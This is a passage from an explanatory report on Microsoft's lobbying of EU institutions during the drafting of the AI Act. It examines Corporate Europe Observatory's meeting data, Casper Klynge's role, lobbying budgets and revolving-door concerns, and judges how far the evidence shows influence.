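Microsoft met EU officials and legislators regularly while they worked on the Act. The most detailed evidence comes from two studies that Corporate Europe Observatory published in February and November 2023. They show that companies had far more meetings about AI than civil society groups did, but they are much weaker evidence of how those meetings changed the law. Neither study mentions Klynge in its main text.

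### Meetings with the Parliament up to January 2023

For the February study, Schyns used freedom of information requests to get emails, minutes and position papers from the Commission and from Sweden's representation to the EU. The group also interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. For the Parliament, it relied on Parltrack, a database of parliamentary activity, which automatically copied the meeting records that members (MEPs) had published. The group counted a meeting as about AI if its entry mentioned AI in any language or named the Parliament's special committee on AI.

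By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 such meetings with 551 different lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the meetings and civil society groups for 13%. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer group BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Siemens had 12 and the campaign group European Digital Rights had 11.

Microsoft's 14 meetings were only about 1.4% of the total, though associations that represented it also had meetings. The study does not date the 14 meetings, and its data run from 2019, before Klynge joined Microsoft, until after he left, so it is unclear how many took place during his tenure. Some may have been about AI in general rather than the Act.

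The data have large gaps. Most MEPs could choose whether to publish their meetings. The only ones who had to publish them were the rapporteurs, who lead the Parliament's work on a law, and the shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups. Some rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs complied only after the researchers contacted them, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings on AI.

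MEPs' assistants did not have to report anything, although they do much of the drafting. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists find it "more productive" to meet assistants. The assistant said that Microsoft, with a team and an office a hundred metres from the Parliament, would already have a relationship with an MEP's staff by the time a law like the AI Act arrived.

Even less information is available on the Council. Its diplomats do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and many national governments have no register that makes such contacts easy to trace. This is a serious gap for Klynge's tenure, because the Council was where governments first debated general-purpose AI.

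The gaps mean the true number of meetings is higher than 1,012, but their effect on industry's 56% share is harder to judge. If MEPs who care about transparency also meet more civil society groups, industry's real share was probably larger.

Schyns wrote for a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the web page presenting the study has a call to sign a petition against secret trilogues. The group therefore had a reason to pick damaging examples. But it explained its counting rules and published the meeting data, so others can check its totals. Microsoft told the group it was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment.

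### Two contacts in 2021

The February study also describes two contacts between Microsoft and the Commission while Klynge ran the company's European government affairs. Microsoft emailed the Commission about its draft on 26 April 2021, five days after publication. According to Schyns, the company asked for a meeting to discuss "the right balance on the regulatory front" and Europe's position between the United States and China, "where AI is less regulated". It also asked which benefits of AI the regulation would help bring about.

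Schyns presents this as the old argument that regulation stifles innovation, with competition from China added. That fairly describes the tone, but the quoted passages are questions and do not ask for changes to the draft. They would also suit a public interview, and Vestager spoke with Klynge at Microsoft's forum around that time, so the email may have been partly about that event.

On 9 July Microsoft's lobbyists met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act. The minutes record a discussion of the EU and US positions on the draft, "including the possible impact on start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). Schyns concludes that Microsoft was privately using small firms as an argument against the Act. This is plausible, since industry groups often made that argument in public, but the quoted line does not show who raised the subject or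 what Microsoft said about it.

Klynge's team was presumably responsible for both contacts. He may have attended the July meeting himself, but the published extracts do not name him.

### Klynge and Microsoft in the EU's records

Organisations declare in the EU Transparency Register how much they spend on lobbying and how many people they employ to do it. The Commission publishes records of the meetings that commissioners, their personal advisers and the heads of its departments hold with lobbyists. LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* combines the register data with the Commission's meeting records. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl run the website.

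LobbyFacts lists roughly 60 of these high-level meetings with Microsoft between March 2020 and September 2022. Most were about subjects other than AI, such as disinformation, trade, privacy, climate policy and the pandemic. Four entries mention AI policy, and the minutes that Schyns obtained add a fifth meeting.

| Date | Who met Microsoft | Subject listed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2020 | An adviser to Commissioner Věra Jourová | Disinformation and AI |
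| 25 September 2020 | The head of the justice department | Data protection, scams, AI and AI liability |
| 28 September 2020 | An adviser to Vestager | Follow-up to the White Paper on AI |
| 28 May 2021 | Three advisers to Commissioner Thierry Breton | Cloud, platforms and AI regulation |
| 9 July 2021 | Roberto Viola | "Ongoing digital files" |

As the last entry shows, a subject line can reveal little about what a meeting covered. Vestager herself met Microsoft in March and May 2022 to discuss "digital policies", while the Council was debating general-purpose AI, so those meetings may have covered the AI Act too. No entry from the rest of Klynge's tenure mentions AI.

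Klynge's name does not appear in any of the entries, which generally list the company and not the people it sent. The entry for 6 January 2021 gives his job title, so he was almost certainly the vice president who met the head of the justice department that day to discuss data transfers to the United States and police access to electronic evidence. A photo caption in Klynge's blog post about his first months at Microsoft also identifies him in a video meeting with Commissioner Mariya Gabriel, probably the one on 18 June 2020 that LobbyFacts lists under the pandemic, research and virtual classrooms.

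Klynge is also missing from the list of Microsoft staff with passes to the Parliament. Cornelia Kutterer had a pass for part of his tenure, which fits her more detailed role on the AI Act. But lobbyists can contact MEPs without a pass, and the register omits the name of the person in charge of a company's EU relations on data protection grounds. His absence from these records is therefore weak evidence that he stayed out of the discussions.

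An earlier report by the two campaign groups, *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), comes closest to linking Klynge to an argument about regulation. It accuses large technology companies of exploiting a fear of China by warning that too much regulation will make Europe fall behind, and its footnote for this claim links to a post on Klynge's Twitter account. The report does not quote the post or name him, so the footnote shows that Bank and colleagues saw him as an example of the argument, but it does not show what he wrote.

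According to Bank and colleagues, Microsoft was then spending €5.25 million a year on EU lobbying, behind only Google and Facebook. It declared the equivalent of 7.5 full-time lobbyists. In the year to June 2024, its declared spending rose to between €7 million and €8 million, while its declared staff fell to the equivalent of 6.7 full-time lobbyists.

These figures are rough. As Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020) notes, companies report their own budgets. Microsoft's figure covers all EU policy, so it does not show how much the company spent on the AI Act. It includes consultants, conferences and blogs, so posts like those Klynge signed would count. It can also leave out national lobbying. Deutscher Bundestag's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2024) is a separate declaration for lobbying the German parliament and the German government, which had a vote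 on the Act in the Council.

Lobbying spending has continued to grow since Klynge left. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports the two groups' finding that Microsoft was among the companies that had significantly increased their budgets. AI was the most lobbied subject in the first half of 2025. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, puts the combined spending of Microsoft and four other large technology companies at more than €35 million in 2025.

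### The meetings of 2023

The November study covers the year after Klynge handed over to Linde. By 12 October 2023, MEPs had registered 277 meetings on AI that year. Of these, 185 were with companies or trade associations, about two-thirds of the total, compared with 56% in the earlier period. About one in ten were with civil society groups. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings, four of them with Microsoft. At the time, the Parliament's two rapporteurs were proposing to classify as high-risk systems such as ChatGPT that write complex texts without human oversight.

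The imbalance was greater among senior Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings they held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten.

Officials did not necessarily hear Microsoft's position in all 84 industry meetings, because "industry" includes both companies that build AI models and companies that buy them, which have opposing interests over who should carry the Act's duties. Companies with a stake in AI also far outnumber campaign groups working on it, so an official who accepted every meeting request would still see more companies. Even so, a ratio of seven to one means that officials had far less opportunity to hear from people AI systems might harm.

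### The claim of inside knowledge

Corporate Europe Observatory's most serious claim about Microsoft is that it must have had "insider knowledge" of the closed trilogue talks. The group bases this on a paper of 13 October 2023, in which Microsoft wanted rules only for the most capable models. On 17 October, the press reported that the negotiators were considering a special tier for such models.

The timing is suspicious, especially since Microsoft called the paper an "updated position". Microsoft was also sharing papers with member states, whose officials would have known about the negotiations. An anonymous technology expert told the group that Microsoft's lobbyists "detect everything".

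But Microsoft could have written that sentence without a leak, because the idea was already in circulation before October. Smith had made a similar proposal in June, and the study itself quotes Google asking in early September for rules that covered only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft may well have known what the negotiators were discussing, but the quoted sentence does not prove it or show who would have told the company.

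### How much the meetings changed

A meeting gives a company access, but showing influence also requires evidence that legislators would have written something different without the meeting. Bank and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the industry's arguments is "hard to measure". Schyns accepts that the Council's secrecy makes it difficult to establish what happened, but writes that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect".

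The timing is some evidence that the meetings had an effect. In the months after lobbying peaked in March 2023, the Parliament moved away from high-risk duties for all general-purpose AI and adopted lighter duties for foundation models. But companies lobby hardest when a decision is close, so the peak would probably have come at the same time even if the meetings had changed nothing.

The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the industry meetings in the February data, and both proposed limited duties for the original developers of general-purpose AI. The Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings and wanted to classify AI with no fixed use as high-risk. These figures are also ambiguous, because lobbyists may have changed some minds but may also have spent their time with MEPs who already agreed with them.

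Governments also had their own reasons to resist rules for models. France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up founded in May 2023, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Mistral had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which raised $500 million that autumn. At a meeting with French and Italian representatives, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

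In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory describes these governments as supporting the large technology companies. It points out that Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had invested in the company, but it lists no ties to Microsoft. By then Microsoft was asking for more regulation than the three governments wanted, so its lobbying is unlikely to explain their position.

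In September 2022 the American government sent the Czech presidency a paper warning that risk management duties for all general-purpose AI providers would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible to meet. Industry associations said much the same that month. Technology companies may have shaped the American position, which would make their influence on the EU partly indirect, but the American government also had its own interest in protecting a successful export industry.

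Microsoft probably had some effect, because it gave legislators detailed wording and had the staff to follow every stage. The meeting records don't show how much of the outcome was due to Microsoft and how much to other pressures. Despite Microsoft's access, the final Act kept the copyright duties the company had opposed.

### The code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar complaint about the code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. In April 2025, it and LobbyControl reported that model developers had attended dedicated workshops with the experts drafting the code, while civil society groups had fewer opportunities to take part.

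In 2026 the group analysed the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of changes to EU digital laws, which included the proposed delay to the high-risk rules. It went through the changes "article by article" and argued that large technology companies had shaped them. Comparing requests with legal text tests influence better than counting meetings, although a match can have other causes, such as similar requests from European companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Microsoft to respond to the analysis and received no reply, according to its *Microsoft did not respond*.

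### Moves between government and industry

The same campaigners object to officials taking jobs with the companies they used to deal with. They worry mainly that these hires give a company contacts and confidential knowledge that others cannot get. Schyns gives the example of Aura Salla, who became a lobbyist for Meta three months after leaving the Commission.

Microsoft was criticized for hiring Nicholas Banasevic, a former senior competition official at the Commission, for a job covering competition and regulation. In a letter, LobbyControl (2024) argued that he was probably using what he had learned at the Commission to help Microsoft, and called for strict enforcement of the rules for EU staff. Armangau (2025) reports in *From Brussels to Microsoft* that the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's approval of the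 move.

The debate also covers people who keep industry posts while working for government. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI*, describes a complaint by four groups, including Corporate Europe Observatory, against the Commission's new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs Siemens's supervisory board.

Klynge's move raises some of the same concerns. His post had covered Microsoft, among other companies, and Microsoft announced his appointment while he was still ambassador. He would have known how a member state's government approached technology policy and whom to contact. But he had not worked for the Commission or enforced competition law against Microsoft, and the EU staff rules at issue in the Banasevic case did not apply to a Danish diplomat.

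There is no known published criticism of Klynge's move. Schyns's study discusses Salla, but not Klynge, in its section on EU officials with close connections to the industry. When Denmark relaunched the ambassador's post in 2020, the foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, called for a "more goal-orientated" effort, Wenande reported. That was at most a mild criticism of how Denmark had used the post, and Kofod did not mention Klynge's new employer in the quoted remarks.
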